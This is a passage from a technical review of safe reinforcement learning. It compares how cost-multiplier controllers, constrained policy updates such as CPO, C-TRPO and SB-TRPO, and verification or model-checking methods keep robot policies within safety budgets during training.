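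Random error in the measured cost affects the proportional and derivative terms most, because they pass it straight to λ, while the integral term averages it out over many rounds. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and each round has 30 episodes, the measured average has a standard error of 3.7, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 5.2. The derivative term also adds a bias, because it counts only increases. Even if the true cost were constant, noise of this size would look like an average rise of about 2 per round and make training too cautious.

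Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both terms. Their proportional term used a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value in each round, and their derivative term compared costs 15 rounds apart. This smoothing brings back some of the delay the controller is meant to remove. With the 95% average, a sudden jump in cost takes about 14 rounds to have half its full effect on the proportional term.

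### Scheduling the budget

Another approach changes the budget d and keeps the update of λ the same. If the cost swings by 10 on either side of the budget, training with a budget of 15 keeps the peaks at 25. Because of these swings, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits than they need. A permanently stricter limit lowers reward, so the designer can start with a low budget and raise it during training.

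Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, developed this idea into a method called Simmer. They had noticed that training with lower budgets usually produced smaller bursts of cost. They hypothesize that the policy quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions under a strict budget and keeps avoiding them when the budget grows.

Simmer gives the policy an extra input, the safety state, which is the budget remaining in the current episode. Without discounting, it starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Sootla and colleagues show why the policy needs this input using an example of two safe routes that cross inside a hazard zone. One route uses most of its budget before the crossing, and the other uses most of it afterwards. A robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed the budget, and it can't tell whether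 switching is safe unless it knows how much budget is left. The safety state also lets one network work with many budgets, because changing the budget only changes the starting value.

Sootla and colleagues propose two schedulers that adjust the budget automatically, because a fixed timetable for raising it could not respond to violations. PI Simmer sets each change using proportional and integral terms on the gap between a planned budget and the measured cost, up to a cap. If the planned budget is 15, it raises the budget when the robot's cost is 10 and lowers it when the cost is 20. Q Simmer learns by reinforcement learning whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. When the robot is clearly over budget, the scheduler gains 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for either other choice. When the robot is clearly under, the scheduler gains 2 for raising, gains 1 for keeping and loses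 1 for lowering. Near the limit, it gains 1 for keeping or raising and loses 1 for lowering.

Sootla and colleagues report that scheduling the budget improved safety during training, both for limits on average cost and for limits that must hold with probability 1. They consider it next to impossible to eliminate violations when an agent starts without a model of its environment. A low budget cannot make the first, random policy safe. The method also assumes that the robot can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. If the first budget is so strict that the robot can only stand still, it learns little that it can use later.

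Raising the cost limit partway through training can make the cost overshoot the new limit. Stooke and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 35 on a goal task and from 50 to 100 on a button task. In both, derivative control made the cost rise more gradually and overshoot less.

### Corrections that depend on the size of the violation

Several methods add an immediate penalty to the policy's objective and leave λ to adapt slowly. An augmented Lagrangian adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, with strength ρ. The effective price of a unit of cost becomes

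max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d)),

which acts like a proportional term. It is already active below the budget: with λ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and d = 25, the price is positive at any cost above 5. Belouadah and colleagues point out a weakness of the standard version, in which ρ is also the learning rate of λ. A value large enough to correct violations quickly can then make λ grow too fast and bring the oscillation back.

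*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty coefficient ρ during training, based on the overall violation, to compensate for the slow response of the multiplier λ. Its constraints must hold in every state, so a network supplies a separate λ for each state. Where the constraint is active, the violation in a state equals the latest change in λ divided by ρ.

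CSPO also takes into account how steeply the cost changes. If a small change in the network changes the cost a lot, a strong correction will overshoot; if the cost hardly responds, a weak correction will take many rounds. To find the right size, Belouadah and colleagues approximate the cost near the current policy by a straight line and calculate the smallest parameter change that removes a fraction α of the excess g:

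Δθ = −α g ∇g / ‖∇g‖²,

where ‖∇g‖ is the steepness. CSPO builds this step into the policy's objective, which gives an effective multiplier of

λ_eff = λ + α max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3. With a steepness of 5, the correction adds 0.12 to λ, and with a steepness of 2 it adds 0.75. Each round of training then runs as follows:

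1. Collect episodes with the current policy and update the networks that predict reward and cost.
2. Estimate ‖∇g‖, limit extreme values of the resulting weight and smooth it over rounds.
3. Update the policy with λ_eff, recomputing the excess as the policy changes but holding λ and the weight fixed. Stop early if the policy has moved too far.
4. Update λ by the ordinary rule.

Because the correction is zero whenever the policy is within budget, any policy that meets the standard first-order conditions for an optimum in CSPO also meets them in the original problem, and vice versa. A single update, if small enough, is guaranteed to reduce the violation only when the excess is larger than roughly δ/α, where δ is a bound on how strongly the reward can pull the policy towards higher cost. Below that level, the reward's pull may outweigh the correction.

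Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 on the speed-limit tasks, where violations tend to be sudden and large, and to 0.3 on the navigation tasks. They also tried setting α automatically to the excess cost over the budget divided by the budget, capped at 1. For example, a cost of 35 with a budget of 25 gives 0.4. This controlled cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently improve reward.

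On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that met the budget. On the wheeled robot's goal task, it earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. HalfCheetah was an exception among the speed-limit tasks, with CSPO earning 2,008 and FOCOPS earning 2,871 within the same budget. CSPO becomes PPOLag when α is zero, and it recovered faster than PPOLag on all nine tasks, which is good evidence that the correction helps. CSPO needs an accurate cost gradient, though, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that the estimate may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. A robot that seldom enters a hazard zone provides little data for estimating the gradient.

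*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the gradual update of λ. After each round, it holds the batch of collected episodes fixed and calculates λ by solving a small problem with one unknown. The policy update of PPO or SAC stays the same. This way, λ no longer has to build up over many rounds, but it still depends on a finite batch of measurements.

### What convergence of the average guarantees

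Some convergence proofs for these alternating updates concern the average of all policies in a run. *ReLOAD* (2023) distinguishes this from convergence of the latest policy. In average-iterate convergence, the average of the first K policies and multipliers approaches a solution as K grows. In last-iterate convergence, the policy and multiplier from round K approach a solution as K grows. Average-iterate convergence does not generally imply last-iterate convergence.

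The toy model with the ordinary update has only the first property. Its average cost converges to 25, but about half of its policies are over budget, and the swings in cost never shrink. The final policy's cost can be anywhere from about 15 to 35, depending on when training stops.

To use the average policy, the robot draws one of the saved checkpoints at random before each episode and follows it until the episode ends. The expected cost is the mean of the checkpoints' costs, so this policy can meet a limit on expected cost, as the coin toss between a fast and a slow route did. An engineer would have to store the checkpoints and accept that some draws select a policy with a cost of 35. Averaging the networks' weights does not give the same result, because the resulting network can behave unlike any of the originals.

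Other methods do have guarantees for the last policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves one for a setting where every state has some chance of being the starting state. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the same question for methods with a quadratic penalty. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) allows for errors in the learned estimates, but one of its bounds multiplies the error by 4/[τ(1 − γ)²], where γ is the discount factor and τ is a setting that must shrink as the required accuracy grows. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 40,000/τ, so the worst-case bound is informative only if the estimates are extremely accurate.

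Even last-iterate convergence describes only where training ends up, so violations along the way need separate bounds. With the proportional term, the toy model converges to a cost of 25, but its first two policies have costs of 35 and 27.5. It would still converge if the first policy had a cost of 60.

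## Policy updates designed to keep every intermediate policy within the budget

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates the cost of a new policy before switching to it and looks for an update whose estimated cost is within the budget, whereas a cost multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained problems that guarantees near-compliance at every update, though the value of that guarantee depends on how far a policy can still exceed the budget.

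### How CPO chooses an update

CPO builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy but does not constrain costs. TRPO measures the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the robot visits. A typical limit is δ = 0.01, which is enough to change a 50/50 choice between two actions to roughly 57/43. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

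CPO must also estimate the cost of policies that the robot has never tried. It uses the advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra cost to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then returns to its current policy π_k. The estimate for a new policy π is

J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the actions come from the new policy but the states come from episodes with the current one. J_c is a discounted cost here, with discount factor γ.

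Each round of training has five steps:

1. Collect episodes with the current policy. Use them to estimate its cost and the gradients g_r and g_c, the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest as the network's parameters θ change.
2. Approximate reward and cost near the current policy by straight lines, and the KL distance by a quadratic with matrix H.
3. Find the parameter change Δθ that maximises g_r · Δθ subject to J_c(π_k) + g_c · Δθ ≤ d and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ. With a single cost constraint, a formula gives the answer directly.
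4. If no step inside the trust region meets the cost limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost most. This is the recovery step.
5. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates of cost and distance also satisfy their limits.

The table shows steps 3 and 4 for an invented network with two parameters. The reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (0, 1), the budget is 25, and the parameters can move a total distance of 1.

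| Current cost | Step | Predicted new cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 20.8 | +5.0 |
| 24.5 | (0.87, 0.50) | 25.0 | +4.6 |
| 25.5 | (0.87, −0.50) | 25.0 | +0.6 |
| 27.0 | (0.00, −1.00) | 26.0 | −4.0 |

At a cost of 20, the constraint has no effect because the best step for reward stays within the budget. At 24.5, CPO turns the step so that it ends exactly at the budget. At 25.5, one update can bring the cost back to the budget and still gain some reward. At 27, no permitted step is long enough to get back to the budget, so CPO takes the recovery step.

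CPO also gets a multiplier for the cost when it solves step 3, but it recalculates this multiplier from scratch in every round, so it can't build up and lag behind as λ does. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while an ordinary multiplier often corrected too much or too little. With a four-legged robot on the circle task, the multiplier version stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350. The robot then learned to run, and its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

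### What the worst-case bound is worth

If step 3 had an exact solution, without the straight-line approximations, the new policy's cost would satisfy

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here d is the cost budget, δ the limit on KL distance and γ the discount factor. The last symbol, ε, measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in the state where this change is largest:

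ε = max over s of |E[A_c(s, a)]|, with a chosen by the new policy.

The extra term is needed because CPO has data only from the current policy, whereas an exact cost estimate would average over the states that the new policy visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that this mismatch adds an error of at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average difference in action probabilities, and that a KL limit of δ keeps this difference below √(δ/2). The extra term is the product of 2γε/(1 − γ)² and √(δ/2). The factor 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, appears twice because changed actions can lead the robot into unfamiliar states at any step, and the consequences can last for about that many steps.

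With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the extra term is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy, so the bound gives no information. A value of ε = 1 is not extreme, since an advantage can be almost as large as 100. At these values of δ and ε, the extra term falls below the largest possible cost only when γ is less than about 0.88, which means a horizon shorter than roughly eight steps.

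The formula still implies that shorter steps make updates safer. If ε stayed at 1, reducing the extra term to 2.5 would require steps about 560 times shorter. But ε also shrinks with the step, and is zero if the policy doesn't change. If the policy changes evenly across states, halving the step cuts the extra term to a quarter, so steps 24 times shorter would be enough. The bound also starts from the budget, not from the previous policy's cost, so small errors don't add up from one update to the next as long as each update has a solution.

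Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that adds the worst-case error to the estimated cost before comparing the total with the budget. If the first policy is feasible, this update always has a solution and every later policy is feasible too. But when γ is close to 1, the added error is so large that the update could hardly change the policy. CPO omits the error term to make training practical, and so loses the guarantee.

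### Where practice departs from the theory

Even the loose bound requires exact knowledge of costs and advantages. A real training run departs from it in several ways:

- CPO estimates the current cost from a limited batch. With 30 episodes and a standard deviation of 20 per episode, a policy with a true cost of 28 appears to be within a budget of 25 about one time in five.
- The straight-line approximation ignores curvature. If the cost rises faster than the line, a step that should end at 25 ends above it. The check in step 5 doesn't fully correct this, because it still uses episodes from the old policy.
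- The advantages come from the cost critic. If the critic underestimates the danger of an action, CPO treats an unsafe update as a safe one.
- The first policy may be infeasible. A wheeled robot with a random network may start well over the budget, and the bound doesn't apply while CPO is taking recovery steps.

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by increasing each step's cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. However, most of their main results show this increased cost, because the algorithm constrains that quantity.

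Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, point to a further weakness of CPO, visible in the first row of the table. The constraint has no influence until the policy is close to the limit, so CPO can approach the limit at full speed. Combined with noisy estimates, this makes the cost oscillate around the budget.

### CPO against cost multipliers

In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave CPO a harder test in Safety Gym. They compared it with multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO on 18 tasks, with a budget of 25 and three seeds per task. The table gives averages at the end of training as fractions of plain PPO's result on the same task. "Excess cost" is how much the final cost exceeds the budget.

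| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of plain PPO's excess cost, while the multiplier methods removed nearly all of it. On the tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, CPO's excess was 1.07, slightly worse than plain PPO's. Ray and colleagues note that CPO's results contradict the 2017 findings. They attribute the results to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than those on which CPO had succeeded.

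CPO may keep exceeding the budget because it doesn't carry past errors forward into later updates. If the budget is 25 and every update ends with a cost 5 higher than predicted, CPO reaches 30 in each round, however long it trains. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost fell to 25.

The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues left out the added safety margin from the 2017 version of CPO, and they tuned each type of algorithm by hand. The multiplier methods were also safer partly because they did very little. On the Doggo tasks they achieved 0% and 5% of plain PPO's return, while CPO achieved 55%. Still, Joshua Achiam, who led the work on CPO and contributed to Safety Gym, accepted the result. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he says the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and led to the work on PID multipliers.

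In most later tests with positive budgets, CPO ended training over the budget, as it did in the navigation test by Eckel and colleagues. Milosevic and colleagues found the same on average across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while TRPO with a multiplier ended within the budget. But TRPO with a multiplier oscillated more than the other methods that ended within the budget, so it had more violations during training than they did.

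The ranking reverses when the budget is zero. *SB-TRPO* compares final costs on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, and CPO had a lower cost than both TRPO and PPO with a multiplier on every task. On the harder version of Point Goal, the costs were 9.3 for CPO, 17 for TRPO with a multiplier and 42 for PPO with a multiplier. But CPO's return was negative on five of the seven tasks. With a zero budget, CPO is over the limit most of the time and keeps taking recovery steps, which are designed to lower the cost without regard to reward.

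A policy can still be unsafe after the feasibility problem is solved. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a variant, PCPO, that first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the constraint, so every update has a solution. In the zero-budget tests, PCPO ended with a cost of 73 on a speed-limit task for a swimming robot, compared with 0.016 for CPO.

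### A barrier inside the trust region

Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, makes the constraint felt before the policy reaches the limit. It changes the way the algorithm measures distance. Let m be the margin between the current cost and the budget, and a the estimated rise in cost from an update. The new distance is

KL + β · [a + (m − a) · ln((m − a)/m)],

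where β sets the strength of the added term. If the estimated rise uses up the whole margin, the distance counts as infinite, so the update is outside the trust region.

For small changes, the bracket is about a²/(2m), so the same rise in cost counts as ten times the distance when the margin is a tenth as large. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, one update can raise the cost by at most about 0.63 when the margin is 20, and by 0.20 when it is 2. This flattens the trust region on the side facing the limit, so the policy tends to move along the limit instead of straight at it. As β approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

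The abstract's claim of "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training" holds for an idealised version of the method, which starts from a safe policy and solves each update exactly. Milosevic and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this update, because it depends on the true costs of the current policy and of a proposed policy that the robot has not yet used. Their theorem on safety during training assumes infinitely small steps and a network that can represent every policy. They conclude that the practical algorithm stays safe if its steps are small enough and its estimates accurate enough, but do not say how small or how accurate for a given task.

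For updates of normal size, they prove a worst-case bound like CPO's, with δ reduced by the part of the distance that the barrier term takes up. In the earlier example, the barrier would have to take up about 99.5% of the permitted distance to bring the extra term down from 1,400 to 100. The practical algorithm also needs a recovery step for policies that start or end up over the budget. This step lowers the cost to below 80% of the limit, or 20 for a budget of 25, before the algorithm optimizes reward again.

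Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on the eight tasks, for ten million steps and with five seeds. They measured safety during training by cost regret, which is cumulative violation without the normalisation. C-TRPO ended training within the budget but exceeded it along the way. Its regret was clearly lower than that of the other methods with high rewards, about the same as that of the more cautious PCPO, and higher than that of P3O, which earned less reward. In most environments the regret levelled off as training went on, which means that violations became rarer or smaller.

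Violations increased when Milosevic and colleagues removed either the barrier or the stricter recovery threshold, so both seem to help. How much the method improves on others is less certain, because rankings may not hold across benchmarks. P3O had the lowest regret in this study but usually the highest cumulative violation in CRAX, which used different tasks and much longer runs.

### When no violation is acceptable

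A budget that allows 25 unsafe steps cannot enforce a rule that must hold at every step. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) replace the budget with a method that discounts future reward after each violation, but they note that it gives no hard guarantee for individual actions.

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), published in December 2025, sets the budget to zero and addresses a problem with CPO's recovery step. Suppose a robot must first decide whether to enter a passage and then whether to drive safely inside it. The best policy enters and drives safely. But as long as the robot might drive unsafely inside, entering more often raises the expected cost. *SB-TRPO* shows in a similar two-decision example that CPO with a zero budget never becomes more likely to enter than it was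 at the start, so it can end up safe without learning the task.

SB-TRPO requires each update to make only part of the cost reduction that is possible within the trust region. If c* is the lowest cost reachable in one update, the new policy must satisfy

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − s · [J_c(π_k) − c*].

The safety bias s was 0.75 in the main experiments. With this value, if the current cost is 20 and one update could lower it to 16, the new policy must have a cost of at most 17. The algorithm can use the rest of the permitted change to improve the reward. With s = 1, the update is the same as CPO's, apart from breaking ties in favour of reward.

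In practice, SB-TRPO calculates the best step for reward and the best step for safety, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the safety step would lower it by 4. To lower the cost by 3, the mixture must give the safety step a weight of 5/6. Both steps are inside the trust region, so the mixture is too, and the method needs no separate recovery phase.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates with s below 1 converge to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. But the method assumes that the policy starts out unsafe and lowers its cost gradually, so early policies break a zero-cost rule by design. *SB-TRPO* says safe exploration is outside its scope because it assumes training in a simulator or another controlled setting, so its main results cover costs at the end of training and not violations along the way.

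The table gives those results for the wheeled robot on the harder version of its goal task, after 20 million steps with a budget of zero.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | 89% |
| CPO | −0.9 | 13 | 82% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.3 | 16 | 75% |
| PPO with multiplier | 2.6 | 54 | 45% |

SB-TRPO is a better compromise than CPO or C-TRPO for someone who needs the robot to do its task. But a third of its episodes still included a violation, and those episodes averaged about 50 units of cost each. It did much better on easier tasks. When the wheeled robot had to circle within set boundaries, 99% of episodes had no violations and the return was 7.5, compared with 0.96 for CPO.

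C-TRPO performs well with positive budgets, but its return was negative with a budget of zero. Its barrier needs a margin below the limit, and a budget of zero leaves none, so the method relies mostly on recovery steps. Its updates support this explanation, since they were usually at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it.

None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. *SB-TRPO* attributes part of the gap to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods, and recommends adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

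## Testing and verifying the policy at successive checkpoints

None of the update rules so far guarantees a safe policy in practice, so engineers have to check the policies that training actually produces. They can run some episodes with each checkpoint and record the cost, but this tests the policy only in the situations that come up in those episodes. Suppose the wheeled robot drives into a hazard zone whenever the goal appears right behind it, and such layouts come up in one episode out of 2,000. A test of 128 episodes would miss the fault 94% of the time. The next update may also change where the robot goes, so a fault that rarely caused violations at one checkpoint can cause many at the next.

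Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs, whether or not the robot ever visits it. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, apply it to policies that give each available action a score and pick the action with the highest. They write a safety rule, called a property, in the form

if x_0 is in [a_0, b_0] and … and x_n is in [a_n, b_n], then y_i < y_j,

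where the x values are the network's inputs and the y values are the scores of the actions. The condition describes a box of situations, such as all those with an obstacle close ahead. The conclusion means that the policy never chooses action i there, because action j always scores higher.

### Interval analysis

Interval analysis tests a property by calculating the range of scores that a box of inputs can produce. Take an invented network for a robot with a hazard zone directly in front of it. The input p measures how directly the goal lies ahead, from 0 (off to the side) to 1 (straight ahead), and q measures how near it is, from 0 (far) to 1 (very near). The network calculates

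h_1 = max(0, p + q − 1) and h_2 = max(0, p − q),

forward = 3h_1 + h_2 and turn = h_2 + 1.

The property is that turn scores higher than forward for every p and q between 0 and 1. The check has four steps:

1. Bound the hidden values. Since p + q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h_1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h_2.
2. Bound the scores. Forward lies between 0 and 4, and turn between 1 and 2.
3. Compare the ranges. If the highest possible forward score is below the lowest possible turn score, the property holds throughout the box. If the lowest forward score is above the highest turn score, it fails throughout the box. Here the ranges overlap, so the result is undecided.
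4. Split every undecided box into smaller ones and repeat.

The table shows the result for four boxes.

| p | q | Forward | Turn | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 2 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | holds |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 3.25 | 1 to 1.25 | fails |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.75 | 1.5 to 2 | undecided |

The robot drives into the hazard zone when the goal is near and straight ahead. In the last box the property does hold, because forward wins only if 3h_1 is above 1, and h_1 is at most 0.25 there. Interval analysis fails to show this because it bounds the two scores separately. The highest forward score assumes h_2 = 1 and the lowest turn score assumes h_2 = 0.5, but h_2 can only have one value at a time. Smaller boxes reduce this error:

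| Equal boxes | Proven safe | Proven unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 16 | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| 64 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Exact answer | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |

A single bad input disproves the property, but proving it requires settling every box. Stopping early still gives guaranteed bounds on the unsafe share, which after 64 boxes must be between 12.5% and 37.5%.

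### Safe rate and violation rate

Corsi and colleagues use this calculation to define two metrics. The safe rate is the percentage of the input box in which the property holds, and the violation rate is the percentage in which it fails. In the invented network, these rates are 77.8% and 22.2%. When there are several properties, each overall rate is the average of the rates for the individual properties.

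The violation rate gives every part of the box equal weight, while a robot may meet some situations daily and others never. A rate of 22.2% therefore doesn't mean that the robot has an accident in 22.2% of episodes, or even in 22.2% of its encounters with hazard zones. The true probability of a violation can be higher or lower, depending on where the robot goes. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate differs from this probability but say it is usually an upper or lower bound on it, which the definition doesn't ensure. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross ice without falling into holes. A policy that copies an expert in every state but one has almost perfect accuracy, but it will perform badly if the one wrong action leads into a hole.

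*Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* (Webb, 2018) weights each input by how likely it is under a model, then estimates the probability of a violation. For a policy in training, that model would have to change at every checkpoint, because each new policy visits different states. The unweighted safe rate has the advantage of applying the same test to every checkpoint.

Exact bounds take a long time to compute, so Corsi and colleagues replace them with sampled ones. They pick random points in each box, run the network on them, and take the lowest and highest outputs as the bounds. In one comparison, the true range of an output over the input box was about 0.0091. Neurify, a formal verification tool, gave a range of 11, more than a thousand times too wide, while 20 sampled points gave 0.0063. On three properties of a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the sampled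 safe rate was within 1% of Neurify's. Neurify took four to six minutes per property, and Corsi and colleagues report that sampling was 527% faster on average.

The drawback of sampling is that the bounds are too narrow, so they can miss violations and prove nothing. In the quarter of the invented network's box where p is below 0.5 and q is above 0.5, the network chooses forward at about 5.6% of points. Twenty random points from that quarter would all miss the region where it does so 32% of the time, and the method would then count the whole quarter as safe. Corsi and colleagues call their approach semi-formal and accept such errors because they want to compare many trained policies rather than certify one.

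### When safety falls after the task is learned

Corsi and colleagues tracked the safe rate of policies during training on three tasks, with five seeds each. The algorithm, Rainbow, maximises reward and has no separate cost constraint.

- In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. When the pole leans close to its limit, the cart must push in the direction that brings it back upright.
- In navigation, a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target without a map, using 19 distance readings and the target's position. If there are obstacles close on its left and in front, it must turn right wherever the target is, and the same applies in mirror image.
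- In trajectory generation, a robot arm has to reach a target. A joint that is already at its limit must not turn any further.

The safe rate was high early in training on all three tasks. Corsi and colleagues explain that the untrained agents mostly stayed still or close to where they started. That can't be the whole explanation, because the safe rate covers the same box of inputs whether or not the robot moves. The arm's rules may be easy to satisfy, since each forbids only one of 12 actions and a network that picked actions arbitrarily would comply about 92% of the time. In either case, a high safe rate at the start is weak evidence that the policy has learned to avoid danger.

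As the agents learned, the safe rate at first followed a trend similar to that of reward or success, and on CartPole it continued to do so. In navigation, however, it dropped around epoch 25,000, many epochs after the success rate had become high. Corsi and colleagues noticed that the robot was learning shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles. The arm's safe rate also declined late in training. An engineer who chose a checkpoint by success rate alone could therefore pick one from after the drop, even though an equally successful and safer one existed.

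This is good evidence that the safe rate can fall late in training while the robot keeps succeeding, but not that more training usually makes policies less safe. The evidence comes from two tasks and one learning algorithm, and the averages over five seeds don't show whether the safe rate fell in every run. A penalty for driving close to obstacles might have prevented the drop. Because the robot kept reaching its targets, the lower safe rate means that the policy responded worse within the chosen boxes, not that measured collisions increased.

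### Simulating from many starting states

Interval analysis checks single decisions, so it can't show whether a wrong turn leads to a crash ten steps later or the robot recovers. Statistical model checking follows the consequences by simulating a model many times, checking each run against a property, and estimating how often the property holds, along with the possible error (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied this to neural networks. The network supplies the simulator with an action at each step, so nobody has to analyse the network's internal calculations. They wanted to use the method partly to find out whether further training improves a policy.

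Unlike an ordinary test, the check can start from any state the engineer chooses, including states the policy seldom reaches by itself. *DeepRacer* (2019) tried a simple version on a small self-driving race car. It tested six checkpoints in simulation from several starting positions, in both directions of travel and with noise added to the actions, then ran each on a real track three times per direction. The checkpoints that did consistently well in simulation also did well on the track. The comparison is rough because each checkpoint had only six track runs.

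Since 2021, researchers have also used such tests to steer training. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) illustrates the method with Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid to a finish line without hitting a wall. The ground is slippery, so the car's attempts to accelerate or brake fail half the time on two of the maps and a tenth of the time on the third. Training works as follows:

1. Train normally for 10,000 episodes.
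2. Simulate the current policy from every free cell of the map and give each cell a score E between 0 and 1, for example the probability of reaching the finish line.
3. Start more of the following episodes in cells with low scores.
4. Train for another 10,000 episodes and test again, for ten tests in all.

If all cells were equally likely starting points before, the new probability of starting in cell i is proportional to

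1 − E_i + 0.2.

Three cells with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would get 17%, 28% and 56% of the new episodes. The added 0.2 keeps the car practising in the good cells so that it doesn't forget what it has learned there. A second version doesn't change the starting points but more often replays stored experience from episodes that began in weak cells.

The tests address the problem that a policy can have a high average reward and still crash when it starts from a few difficult places, such as dead ends where the car must first drive away from the finish. Raising the penalty for crashes doesn't solve this, because the car then learns to drive in circles. With deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, the evaluation stages cut the variance in return between starting cells by up to about 40%. The improvement was clearest on the most complex map, a maze. With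 a refined version of deep Q-learning, the average over the maze hardly changed, but the probability of reaching the finish from the dead ends increased. Results were similar in MiniGrid, where an agent has to get past six randomly moving obstacles.

The method helped less with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy directly, as PPO does. That algorithm failed to find the finish from most of the maze, and the tests only somewhat enlarged the area from which it succeeded. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs, so its figures do not show what a typical run would achieve.

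Testing has a cost as well. Each score in the example had to be within ε = 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, which allows an error probability of κ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a sufficient number of simulations is

n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²) = 738

per cell. On a map with 200 free cells, one round of tests would take about 148,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 training episodes between rounds, though more efficient sampling may need fewer. The comparison in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* gives every method the same number of training episodes and doesn't count these simulations. On a real car, the crashes during tests would matter as much as those during training.

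The method also assumes that episodes can begin in many different places, so it doesn't directly suit a task with a single starting state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a framework called RARE. It saves states the agent passes through, tests the policy from a selection of them at regular intervals, and starts new episodes from those where the policy does badly.

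RARE also accounts for states where no policy can do well. If a car is so close to a wall that even the best policy crashes 70% of the time, more practice can't raise the score above 0.3. RARE therefore ranks states by the difference between the best score it has recorded nearby and the current score. On an example map with a single starting line, the car trained with RARE reached the finish with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which also restarts from saved states but doesn't test the policy from them.

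Restarting is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state. Otherwise, a separate policy has to bring the agent back to that state first. On a physical robot, this means repeatedly putting the robot in the situations it handles worst. Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis, notes that researchers had so far shown RARE to be effective only in discrete settings, such as these grids.

### Using violated properties as a penalty

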